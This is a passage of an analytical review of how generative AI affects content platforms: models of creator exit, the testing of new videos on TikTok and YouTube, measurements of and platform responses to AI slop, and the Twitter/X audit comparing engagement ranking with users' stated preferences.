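*How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (Esmaeili, Lim and colleagues, 2024) presents a bleaker model, in which people eventually stop creating content on each topic. Creators can only delay that point and earn as much as possible before it.

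Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Content Platforms*, simulated markets in which generators learn from human data. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a later simulation in which generated work also makes searching harder for everyone. Its generators have 5% of a human's costs but can reach only 65% of the best human quality. Human creators whose work would be only slightly better than the generator's can't charge enough extra to cover their costs, so the middle of the market empties. The number of human creators falls from 50 to almost zero, then recovers to nine, or 18% of the original number. Zhang and Zhang searched for settings under which some humans would survive, so the 18% isn't a forecast. The limit on the generator's quality is an assumption, and the stock-image results already cast doubt on it.

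### Changing how the platform divides exposure

The rule for dividing exposure can matter as much as the number of generated pictures. Here are the ten illustrators again, facing 200 generated pictures under four different rules:

| Rule | Revenue per illustrator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure for every picture | €333 | All leave |
| Exposure in proportion to quality, with human pictures rated four times as high | €667 | All stay |
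| Each viewer sees the best match, and each illustrator is the best match for 7% of viewers | €700 | All stay |
| Every viewer sees the same winner | €10,000 for one at most | At least nine leave |

Under the quality rule, the number of generated pictures still affects illustrators' revenue. If it doubles to 400, each illustrator's revenue drops to €500 and illustrators start to leave. Under the best-match rule, extra generated pictures harm illustrators only if one suits a viewer better than their work does, which becomes more likely as the number grows. Personalised ranking could therefore protect human creators, but only those whose work some viewers clearly prefer.

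Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026) studied what happens when each creator's work also improves other people's, because AI tools learn from it or look it up, in *Content Creation with Spillovers*. Creators may then work less and rely on everyone else. Ohayon and colleagues prove that giving all exposure to the best work, or dividing it in proportion to quality, can leave creators with no stable outcome, meaning that at least one of them always wants to change what they are doing.

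One proposal is to reserve a maximum share of attention $p_i$ for each creator, who receives $p_i$ multiplied by the quality of the work. Anything left over can go to generated filler instead of to rivals. Suppose two creators each have costs equal to 0.3 of the value of all attention on the platform. Each produces work of quality 0.5 alone, or 0.75 if the other works too. A creator working alone needs a reserved share of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the platform can't reserve that much for both. If both work, each needs only 0.3/0.75 = 0.4, which the platform can reserve for both.

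This arrangement always has a stable outcome, but it can also have a worse one. If one creator stops, the other receives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is less than the cost, and stops too. Ohayon and colleagues assume that creators settle on the outcome best for all of them. One of their algorithms supports as many creators as possible, starting with the cheapest, and gives each just enough to break even. It comes close to the best possible total quality in large random markets, where costs are unrelated to quality. If good work costs more to make, choosing the cheapest creators could be a serious mistake.

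### What creators need from a recommender system

A creator needs enough exposure for the platform to judge each new work, and enough income to pay for the next one. If a work receives $n$ trial showings, the creator receives $V$ showings in total, each showing pays $r$, and the next work or month of work costs $C$, these needs are

$$n \geq \frac{4q(1-q)}{d^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad rV \geq C.$$

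The expression on the left is a standard rule for sample sizes, where $q$ is the share of viewers who like the work and $d$ is the error the platform can tolerate. To measure a rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points, the platform needs to show a picture 400 times. If the illustrators' platform sets aside 5% of its million views for trials, it can give 500 to each of 100 human pictures. When 200 generated pictures arrive, each of the 300 pictures gets only 167.

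A platform can show pictures often enough to judge them without giving illustrators enough views to earn a living. With equal exposure and 200 generated pictures, each picture gets over 3,000 views, which is plenty to judge it, but an illustrator gets only about 33,000 of the 60,000 views a month needed to cover €600. Under the best-match rule, all ten illustrators could earn a living, but only after the platform has learned which users their pictures suit. The models by Jagadeesan, Yao and Ohayon leave out this learning stage, so they probably understate the danger to newcomers.

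Sellers also need the income soon enough to stay in the market. In the 2026 simulation by Zhang and Zhang, creators leave when their savings run out, and most leave before they can develop skills that the generator lacks.

A platform may have its own reasons to support creators. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) studies an advertising-funded platform that uses exposure to motivate creators. Its most profitable algorithm sometimes recommends work that viewers would be better off skipping, because the exposure keeps the creator producing. But the platform supports creators selectively, and exposure changes abruptly at a certain level of ability (an "attention cliff"). Two creators of nearly equal ability could therefore get very different amounts of exposure, even though the platform knows each one's exact ability.

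## TikTok and YouTube: testing new videos when uploads multiply

A platform that wants to support good creators first has to find them. People who open TikTok or YouTube Shorts mostly watch whatever the app plays next, whereas buyers of stock images search for what they want. A new video on these apps therefore depends heavily on the recommender system for its first audience.

### From a hundred viewers to thousands

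Zou and Xu describe how short-video apps choose which new videos to promote. The app first shows a newcomer's video to about 100 people who might be interested. If they respond better than people usually do to similar videos, the app shows it to about 500 more, then to a larger group, and stops when the response falls short. These numbers are illustrative, and the description comes from Zou and Xu's work in the industry, not from the platforms. But the design makes sense, because the app uses a large audience to test only those videos that have already done well with a small one.

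The first stage has to cover every upload, so that is where volume causes trouble. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 trial showings a day and divides them equally. One video appeals to 20% of viewers and another to 10%. If each gets $n$ showings, the normal approximation gives the chance that the better video scores higher as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(0.2-0.1)\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{0.2\times0.8+0.1\times0.9}}\right)=\Phi(0.2\sqrt{n}),$$

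where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

| Uploads a day | Showings each | Better video scores higher | Weaker video gets likes from at least 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 98% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 74% | 26% |

With ten showings, the two videos tie about a fifth of the time, and the 74% figure in effect includes half of those ties as wins.

The last column matters more for the next stage. Suppose one upload in twenty is as good as the better video, the rest are like the weaker one, and the pass mark is 20%. With 10,000 uploads, about 290 videos pass, and showing each to 500 people takes 145,000 showings. With 100,000 uploads, about 28,000 pass, which takes 14 million showings. A tenfold increase in uploads therefore increases the showings needed in the second stage about a hundredfold. The platform could raise the pass mark from two likes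 in ten to four, which would stop nearly all the weaker videos but also reject 88% of the good ones.

### What a platform can do about it

The simplest response to more uploads is to run more trial showings. If a million trial showings were 5% of everything the platform displays, giving 100,000 uploads a hundred showings each would take up half of all viewing. People upload more than 100 million items to TikTok every day, according to Fast Forward's *TikTok Lets You Filter Out Its Billion AI Videos*, so a hundred showings each would come to 10 billion a day. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites research in which the median user watched about 90 videos a day. If a tenth of those were trials, TikTok would need about 1.1 billion people watching that much every day to fit them all in.

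A platform can also use software to reject copies and obvious spam before the trial, so they don't use up viewers' time. It's much less clear that software can recognise a good video, given how poorly language models have done at scoring stories.

The third option is to rely on the creator's record. Suppose the platform treats a newcomer's record as 1 like in 10 showings and an established creator's as 20 likes in 100, then adds the new video's trial results to its creator's record. If the newcomer's video gets 2 likes in 10 showings, its estimate is 3/20, or 15%. If the established creator's video gets none in 10, its estimate is 20/110, or 18%, so the platform would promote it even though nobody in the trial liked it. This method is statistically sound, since past videos do help to predict the next one, but it favours established creators, and more so as trials get shorter.

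Zou and Xu expect platforms to go this way. They think a platform can accept a talented newcomer going unnoticed, but not a creator who attracts advertisers leaving for a rival.

### Will the trial system fail?

Zou and Xu go further and argue that trial viewing will stop working altogether. Their argument starts from a new way of making explainer videos, which spread after the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. People ask the model to write a program that draws every frame. Zou's team used to need five days for a five-minute science video and now makes three to five a day, or about twenty if nobody checks the quality.

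They distinguish "service-type" videos, which people watch to meet a need, from "work-type" videos, which people watch for their own sake. Anyone can now make the first kind, while the second still needs someone with something to say. Good videos therefore become a smaller share of uploads just as trials become less accurate. Zou and Xu simulated three stages with 100, 500 and 2,500 viewers per video, a fixed total number of showings at each stage, and good videos making up 5% of uploads at the start:

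| Growth in uploads | Share of good videos in the top pool |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 times | Nearly all |
| 10 times | About 12% |
| 100 times | About 0.1% |
| 100 times, if good videos multiply equally | About 10% |
| 3 times, if all the added videos are made to pass the trial | About 7% |

The parameters are invented. When they were halved or doubled one at a time, good videos fell below half of the top pool once uploads reached anywhere between three and forty times their original number.

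The result in the fourth row depends heavily on the assumption that every upload gets a trial. A platform with a hundred times as many uploads could instead pick one in a hundred at random and test those as thoroughly as before. If the number of good videos had also increased a hundredfold, the top pool would again be nearly all good. Viewers would notice no difference, but creators would have only a 1% chance of getting each upload tested.

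Testing only a random hundredth of the uploads doesn't work if the number of good videos stays the same, because the sample would contain only a hundredth of them. Zou and Xu illustrate this case with a single-stage trial that passes 90% of good videos and 10% of mediocre ones. If good videos are 0.05% of uploads, they make up less than 0.5% of those that pass. Three independent stages of the same accuracy would raise the figure to about 27%. Real stages are not independent, since a video with a gripping opening and nothing worthwhile after it may pass all three.

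It's also doubtful that total uploads have grown anywhere near tenfold. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up public counts from six providers of video generators and gets about 6.2 billion videos a year, or 17 million a day. More than half come from one product, Grok Imagine. Even if people posted all of them to TikTok, they would equal only about 17% of its present uploads. The count leaves out some generators, as well as the program-drawn videos that worry Zou and Xu, for which no platform has published figures. And many ordinary uploads are clips for friends, so competition for strangers' attention may have grown faster than total uploads. Still, the hundredfold growth in the model is based on what one team can produce in a day, which is a poor guide to growth across a platform with millions of uploaders.

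They propose that machines check whether service-type videos are good enough and that trusted people judge the rest. They call this the BoLe system, after a man in ancient China famous for judging horses. They suggest that an expert's careful viewing may be worth hundreds or thousands of ordinary swipes, without using any of the public's attention. The writing site Medium has worked partly like this since 2023, with invited editors nominating stories for wider distribution.

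Nobody has measured what an expert's viewing is worth, and publishers' and record labels' poor record at picking hits is a reason for caution. Covering all of TikTok's uploads would also take half a million judges if each could watch 200 videos a day. Covering one in a thousand would take only 500, but something else would have to choose which videos they watch. Judges could therefore replace the later stages of a trial more easily than the first. Zou also has a personal connection to the idea, having joined a closed test of such a system as a judge on the Chinese app WeChat in October 2026.

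### What new accounts see

If trials are failing, many poor AI-generated videos should be reaching viewers. The most widely quoted measurement of this "AI slop" is Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, which uses data from May 2026. Kapwing opened a new TikTok account, scrolled through the first 500 videos and classed 294 of them, or 59%, as slop. In an earlier test with a new YouTube account, it classed 104 of the first 500 Shorts, or 21%, as slop.

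Kapwing defines slop as "careless, low-quality content" that people generate automatically to farm views or sway opinion, but it counted any video with obviously AI-generated visuals, plus low-quality compilations with AI scripts and voices. That count would include carefully made videos that were obviously generated and might miss careless ones that looked real. Kapwing gets publicity from such reports, but it sells video-editing tools with AI features, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how bad AI videos are.

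The bigger problem is that each figure comes from a single account. TikTok's recommendations depend largely on watch time, and studies reviewed in *Towards an Automated Framework* found that its feed often adapts within 200 videos. If Kapwing's tester paused on suspicious videos to classify them, the extra watch time may have led TikTok to recommend more of them. The two tests were also about half a year apart, so some of the difference between TikTok and YouTube could be growth over time.

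Researchers have mostly avoided this kind of test. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a report by the research group AI Forensics, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) studied search results instead because feeds depend heavily on each user's behaviour. They examined the top 30 results for 13 hashtags, such as #health and #history, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated images or video, and accounts that specialise in automated production had posted over 80% of these. Instagram had far fewer. The hashtags were a small selection, and the share of slop varies widely by topic. Kapwing classed 57% of videos under popular tags for children as slop, but only about 1% of those under fashion tags.

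No academic audit appears to have measured how much generated video long-standing users see. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising on TikTok, warns that new accounts may not reflect what the system does for people with a longer history. Any recommender system also has the least data about new users, so it recommends whatever has broad appeal, as in the Netflix model.

A rough comparison suggests that volume isn't the only cause. TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025 and over 3 billion by August 2026, according to *先生成后治理* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a New York Times report. That is an increase of about 6 million a day, or 6% of uploads. If TikTok's labels catch only a third of generated videos, the true share would be nearer 19%, still far below 59%. On these numbers, the recommender system must have favoured slop, at least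 for that one account, and the "sheer saturation" that Kapwing suggests as a possible cause can't be the full explanation.

Some channels of AI-generated videos have found huge audiences on YouTube. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (DFRLab, 2026) describes more than two dozen coordinated channels that imitated news reports and sometimes inserted invented events. Together they had nearly two billion views and close to two million subscribers, or roughly a thousand views per subscriber. Unless bots produced many of the views, this suggests that most came through recommendations or search. *Going down the tubes* (Down, 2025) reports that a Kapwing survey of 15,000 leading channels found 278 that posted only slop. Those 278 channels had 63 billion views and earned an estimated $117 million a year.

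### Removing networks of channels

YouTube has since removed some of these channels. By January 2026, 16 of the 100 largest slop channels on Kapwing's list had disappeared or lost all their videos, according to The Express Tribune's *YouTube cracks down, deletes 4.7b views of AI spam videos*.

Google researchers Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report a much larger clean-up in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*. Their system terminated 130,000 channels on "a major Online Video Platform" in six months. The channels belonged to 50,000 clusters, an average of fewer than three each. The system looks for groups of linked accounts instead of judging videos one by one. Louderback, who writes a newsletter for creators, says its signals include the timing and speed of uploads, shared scripts and similar titles. *The Synthetic Gap* (Jalali, Wang and colleagues,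 2026), another Google paper, explains that looking for groups is necessary because generative AI lets spammers make every video slightly different, so software that looks for duplicates misses them.

The figure of 130,000 is credible but not official. The platform is very probably YouTube, though Outlook Respawn notes that Google has not confirmed it. A second version of the abstract, by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), omits the removals and describes only a test on 16,250 suspicious channels a week. In that test, the system wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of legitimate channels, which would be at most eight a week. YouTube told the New York Times that the research does not reflect all its safeguards, which include protection for people who use AI for legitimate purposes.

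Like Deezer's detector, Google's system doesn't take up viewers' time. It also targets mass production directly, which a quality filter can't do if each video is passable. But some people legitimately run several channels or publish often from a template. The Next Web's *YouTube’s AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* reports that YouTube's clean-up has also affected people who make their own videos but never show their faces.

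TikTok removes far fewer AI videos than it labels. In the first three months of 2026 it took down about 377,000 videos for breaking its AI rules, or roughly one for every 24,000 uploads, according to 凤凰网. In July it announced a test of software to detect accounts that post AI spam about politics, finance and medicine (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*). Snapchat has gone further than TikTok or YouTube and decided to stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, which is close to Deezer's policy on music (Hutchinson, 2026, *Can the apps stop AI slop?*).

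### Making slop less profitable

Stanusch and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from the news site 404 Media, describe mass uploading as "brute forcing" the algorithm. The uploader doesn't know which video will succeed and so tries as many as possible. If $p$ is the chance of a hit, $R$ is what a hit earns and $c$ is the cost of a video, this pays whenever

$$pR > c.$$

If one video in 1,000 succeeds and earns $500, the average video earns 50 cents. That is too little to justify spending a day on each video, but it leaves a good profit if each costs ten cents to make. Short trials increase the profit because more weak videos pass by luck, which raises $p$.

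YouTube's pay rules reduce $R$. YouTube gives creators 55% of the net advertising revenue from long videos. Michigan Public (2025) interviewed a student who earned $9,000 in one month from AI videos that took an hour or two each. In July 2025 YouTube renamed its rule against "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content" and clarified that the rule covers mass-produced videos, which YouTube said had never been eligible for payment.

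A year later YouTube renamed the rule again, to "Generic or Repetitive Content", and listed three kinds of video it covers. According to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (2026), these are formulaic, repetitive videos, emotionally manipulative ones, and ones in which AI-generated people discuss sensitive subjects. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* gives health, finance and law as examples of such subjects. A channel that uploads many videos of these three kinds can't earn advertising money. A YouTube spokesperson told Tubefilter that this was a clarification and not a new policy, so any effect must come from stricter or better-understood enforcement.

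These rules take away a channel's advertising revenue, but the channel can still appear in recommendations, use up trial showings and make money by selling something. They also do nothing to deter people who want political influence.

### Letting viewers choose

In November 2025, TikTok announced that it would test a setting that lets people choose to see more or less AI-generated content, alongside similar settings for topics such as dance and sport. TikTok (2025) explained that the setting adjusts the feed but doesn't remove such content entirely. The company still described it as a test in March 2026 and was testing it in the United States that August. YouTube has no equivalent setting. In *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It*, Oisin (2026) suggests only indirect measures, such as limiting time on Shorts.

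A setting like this can only act on videos the platform has identified as AI-generated. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded the output of ten popular AI tools to TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X. The platforms labelled only 61% of the files, even though they carried standard digital marks of their origin. Among real posts about sensitive topics such as politics and health, only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified had a platform's label. If a feed contained 59 generated videos in every 100, as in Kapwing's test, and the setting removed every labelled one, a 61% labelling rate would leave 23 generated videos among 64, or 36% of the feed. At a 33% labelling rate, the share would still be 49%.

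Creators also have a reason to avoid labels, because some studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that labelled posts get less engagement. This reason becomes stronger as more people use the setting.

Older controls don't depend on labels, but users doubt that they work. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) cites complaints that TikTok's "Not Interested" button doesn't stop similar videos from appearing. The study proposes copying an artificial account so that both accounts have the same history, then using the button on only one. Any lasting difference between their feeds beyond random variation would be the button's effect.

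LinkedIn added a button in July 2026 that lets people report AI slop. These reports can help LinkedIn judge a post for everyone, whereas TikTok's setting changes only one person's feed. But people are bad at recognising AI-generated posts, and some may report posts they merely dislike.

### Why engagement systems promoted it

These systems did what their designers built them to do. A trial measures whether people keep watching, and Zou and Xu point out that this depends heavily on the cover and the first three seconds. Mass producers can test thousands of openings and copy those that work. As they do, a high trial score becomes weaker evidence about the rest of the video. Showing the video to more people doesn't solve the problem if the later stages measure the same thing.

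Engagement also includes reactions other than approval. Kapwing quotes the BBC journalist Joe Tidy as saying that comments attacking AI posts often get far more likes than the posts themselves. Unless the software analyses what the comments mean, it treats a video that draws an angry discussion as a success. People may also watch out of curiosity, or to work out whether a video is real. Some viewers enjoy these videos, as TikTok maintains, so not all of the exposure was a mistake.

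The platforms also had little reason to intervene at first. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) argues that they funded slop through their payments to creators while building their own AI video tools. Paul Shovlin, an AI specialist at Ohio University, told the New York Times that slop raised engagement on many platforms before it made good content hard to find. If so, a test lasting a few weeks could have shown a benefit even if the long-term effect was harmful.

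Since March 2026, YouTube has asked some viewers whether videos seem like AI slop, in addition to its automated and human checks. According to The Next Web, YouTube has not said how much weight it gives their answers, or whether enough bad ratings would reduce a video's exposure.

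## Twitter's ranking algorithm: engagement compared with what users say they want

When YouTube asks viewers whether a video seems like slop, it collects opinions, which watch time doesn't measure. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an audit of Twitter, compares engagement with users' opinions post by post. The data were gathered in February 2023, a few months before Twitter became X, and the final version appeared in the journal PNAS Nexus in 2025. The posts date from before the flood of AI-generated content, so the audit tests only whether ranking for engagement finds what audiences value.

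### Ten posts from each feed

One of Twitter's two feeds listed the newest posts from the accounts a person followed, and the other ranked posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023 the ranking used ten such predictions, including whether the person would repost, reply, or stay on a post for at least two minutes.

Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts in any order, so comparing the ranked feed with the chronological one helps separate the effect of the ranking from people's choices of whom to follow. Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but most couldn't separate the two effects.

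The researchers recruited 806 American adults through a website for paid online tasks. All used Twitter at least a few times a week and said they followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension saved the first ten posts of each person's ranked feed while covering the screen, so participants didn't see them in advance. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed. They left out advertisements.

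Participants then judged all of the roughly twenty posts in random order. For each one, they rated the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves. If a post was political, they also judged its leaning and whether it attacked the other side. They also said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter, which gave the researchers a stated preference for every post.

The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely answers varied for the chronological feed.

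| | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranking had a large effect on anger and a modest one on how much people valued the posts. If answers followed a bell curve, a random post from the ranked feed would be angrier than one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time, or 70% for political posts. A ranked political post would be more wanted than a chronological one about 45% of the time.

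Posts in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD each. Readers felt worse about those opponents after reading these posts, but also slightly happier. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel less angry, sad and anxious as well, but they did not.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But judged by what users said, the ranking was barely better than no ranking, and it was worse for politics.

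However, the small overall gain suggests that the ranking chose non-political posts reasonably well, and most songs, novels and cooking videos are closer to those than to political argument. The audit is strong evidence that engagement differs from what users say they want in political posts, but it doesn't prove that engagement is a bad guide for all content.

The results hold up well statistically. The researchers had announced their hypotheses in advance, and every significant result survived a correction for testing 26 outcomes. GPT-4's judgments of the posts' emotions and politics showed the same pattern. But the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and judging twenty posts in a row is quite different from scrolling through a feed.

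### Re-ranking by users' own ratings

Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so posts. A post scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, −1 if they did not, and 0 if they were indifferent. The ten highest-scoring posts made up the new feed, with ties broken at random.

This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the ranked one, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. (People wanted its posts more too, but that is true by construction.)

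However, the feed became calmer mainly because it dropped posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in the engagement feed, and readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between the two feeds. A platform that ranked posts only by users' ratings might therefore show them a more pleasant feed that challenged their views less.

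A small change in the rule avoided much of this. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, hostile posts became much rarer and people saw no more of their own side than before. The tie-break has a lot of influence because there are only three possible scores, so many posts tie.

The side effect may also be partly due to the small pool of posts, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. People might welcome civil posts from their opponents if the pool contained more of them. The effect also depends on the groups studied. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook by Agan and others, who defined groups by race or religion and found the reverse. In that research, ranking by engagement increased exposure to a person's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it.

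### Impulsive and considered wants

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers a model of why people might engage with things they don't want. In the model, a user's impulses conflict with their considered wishes. The platform wants to make users happy, but it can observe only what they do.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A feed mixes one-minute cooking lessons with one-minute quarrels. After a lesson, the viewer keeps watching with probability 0.5, and after a quarrel with probability 0.9. On reflection, the viewer thinks a lesson is worth 3 points and a quarrel nothing. Every minute costs 1 point, because the viewer could have done something else with it. If a share $x$ of the clips are quarrels, the average length of a session in minutes, $L$, and its net value, $V$, are

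$$L = \frac{1}{0.5-0.4x}, \qquad V = L\,(2-3x).$$

| Share of quarrels | Minutes watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | +4.0 |
| 25% | 2.5 | +3.1 |
| 50% | 3.3 | +1.7 |
| 75% | 5.0 | −1.3 |
| 100% | 10.0 | −10.0 |

People watch a feed of quarrels for five times as long as a feed of lessons, but they value it far less. An engineer who tests each change by watch time would approve every move from one row of this table to the row below.

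Once quarrels make up more than two-thirds of the feed, the viewer would be better off not opening the app. A viewer who realises this may delete it, and viewing then drops from over four minutes to none. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan derive the same pattern, in which changes steadily raise engagement until users suddenly quit.

More engagement can be good in this model. If better lessons raised the chance of continuing from 0.5 to 0.7, people would also watch a lessons-only feed for 3.3 minutes, but its net value would be +6.7 instead of +1.7. A platform that measured only watch time couldn't tell these two cases apart.

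In a later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and asked them about 19 personal values, such as tolerance and hedonism. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, but the posts that the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them (described in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

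Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but they were where people engaged most with posts that went against their values. If the algorithm treats an angry reply as a sign of interest, it will show the person more of what made them angry. The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said afterwards that the software's reply predictions had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait". The researchers don't know why the pattern was stronger among Democrats.

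*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports another experiment, in which people could arrange their feeds by the values they said mattered to them, using a language model to label the posts. The resulting order was uncorrelated with the order of the engagement feed.

### Why surveys aren't the truth either

One could object that people's behaviour shows what they want more accurately than their answers do. Someone may ask for serious news because it sounds respectable and then enjoy the jokes. The model of conflicting wants assumes that what people want on reflection should take priority, but a person who always says they should relax less may be too hard on themselves.

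People also answer a different question from the one a platform means to ask. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first, but they also considered what other people ought to see. And they judged the balance and diversity of the whole feed, which a question about a single post can't measure.

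Survey answers are also scarce. Suppose a platform asks about one viewing in 10,000 and a tenth of people answer. A post with 100,000 views gets one answer on average, and a new video with 100 trial showings almost certainly gets none. The platform can train a model to predict the missing answers, but the model has to rely on behaviour and the post's content, which brings back some of the original problem. Stated preferences are therefore least available for new items from unknown creators, where a flood of uploads makes them most needed.

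None of this is a reason to dismiss the audit's result. Social pressure might lead people to understate how much they enjoy political fights, but the model of conflicting wants fits their behaviour just as well and also explains why people can use a service heavily and regret it.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

The audit measured reactions to single posts, not lasting effects on people. Early studies mostly found no evidence that ranking has such effects. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that restored a chronological feed, found no detectable effect on political polarisation.

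More recent experiments did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved these posts up or down. This shifted people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The extension worked without X's cooperation, which shows that outsiders can test a ranking rule on a live platform.

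A much larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such changes last and what the platform loses from them. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, which a browser extension applied to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months in 2024.

| Outcome | Average effect of the alternative rankings |
|---|---|
| Index of hostility between parties | −0.03 SD |
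| Gap in warmth towards own and other party | −1.5 points out of 100 |
| Time on Facebook | −22 seconds a day |
| Time on Reddit | −12 seconds a day |
| Time on X | +19 seconds a day |
| Wellbeing | No effect found |

The effect on hostility was tiny, and people in the alternative groups reported more negative experiences on social media. The most useful result for a platform may be that time spent barely changed, so a platform need not lose much of its audience by using a different ranking. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that the effects would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking. The extension used in the study worked only on desktop computers, while most people use their phones, and it couldn't change what journalists and politicians chose to post.

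*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment on 4,965 American users. The researchers switched the ranked feed on for some people who had been using the chronological feed, and off for others who had been using the ranked one. People who were switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party identification did not change.

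Switching the ranked feed off didn't reverse these effects. According to the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, people kept following accounts they had started to follow because of the algorithm. This may be why the earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found so little. They turned the ranking off for people who had used it for years, so some of its influence could have remained in the accounts those people followed. For the same reason, the chronological feed in Milli's audit was not entirely free of the algorithm's influence, and the audit may understate the total effect.

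### How X ranks posts now

X still uses the same basic formula as Twitter did. A copy of the documentation from X describes a score that adds up predicted reactions, each with its own weight:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k P_k.$$

Here $P_k$ is the predicted chance of a reaction, such as a like or a reply, and $w_k$ is the number of points it is worth. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Twitter's 2023 code gave a like 0.5 points, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes. A 2% predicted chance of an angry reply therefore added as many points to a post's score as a 54% predicted chance of a like.

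Almost everything else has changed. Since January 2026, X has used a model derived from Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, in place of features that engineers designed by hand (PPC Land dates the announcement to January 20). In July it began to favour posts from people whom a user follows and who follow the user back (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). Bier says that X multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Nobody outside X appears to have confirmed that figure.

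On August 13, 2026, X published the weights its ranking algorithm uses. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as a like. In October, Musk said X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026). That may reduce the influence of angry replies, but reading time is still a form of engagement, and people also read things that annoy them.

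Negative feedback now carries a lot of weight. Peter Mick, a user who studies each release with an AI model's help, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a like is worth 0.708 points and a tap on "not interested" is worth −55.72. Counting only these two reactions, a post that 1% of viewers dismiss needs likes from 79% to break even. This brings stated preference into the formula, since users tap the button to say what they want. But Twitter's 2023 formula also gave negative feedback a high weight, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted at the time, and the audit still found a mismatch.

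The audit's percentages therefore describe a system that no longer exists. Data from late 2024 show that a mismatch still existed after Twitter became X, but they also predate the Grok-based model. The published code doesn't settle whether a mismatch remains. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says that a release built around the new model is less transparent than it looks. Earlier code contained rules that people could read, while a trained model's ranking criteria are encoded in learned numbers that are hard to interpret. Repeating Milli's survey with today's feed would be a practical test.

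### Many variants and one objective

If AI makes posts easy to produce, a small mismatch between what gets engagement and what users say they want could become a large one, because a producer can make many versions of a post and keep whichever gets the most engagement. This is an inference. Milli and colleagues mention that ranking may change what people produce, but their audit didn't measure that effect, and none of the feed experiments varied how easily producers could make posts.

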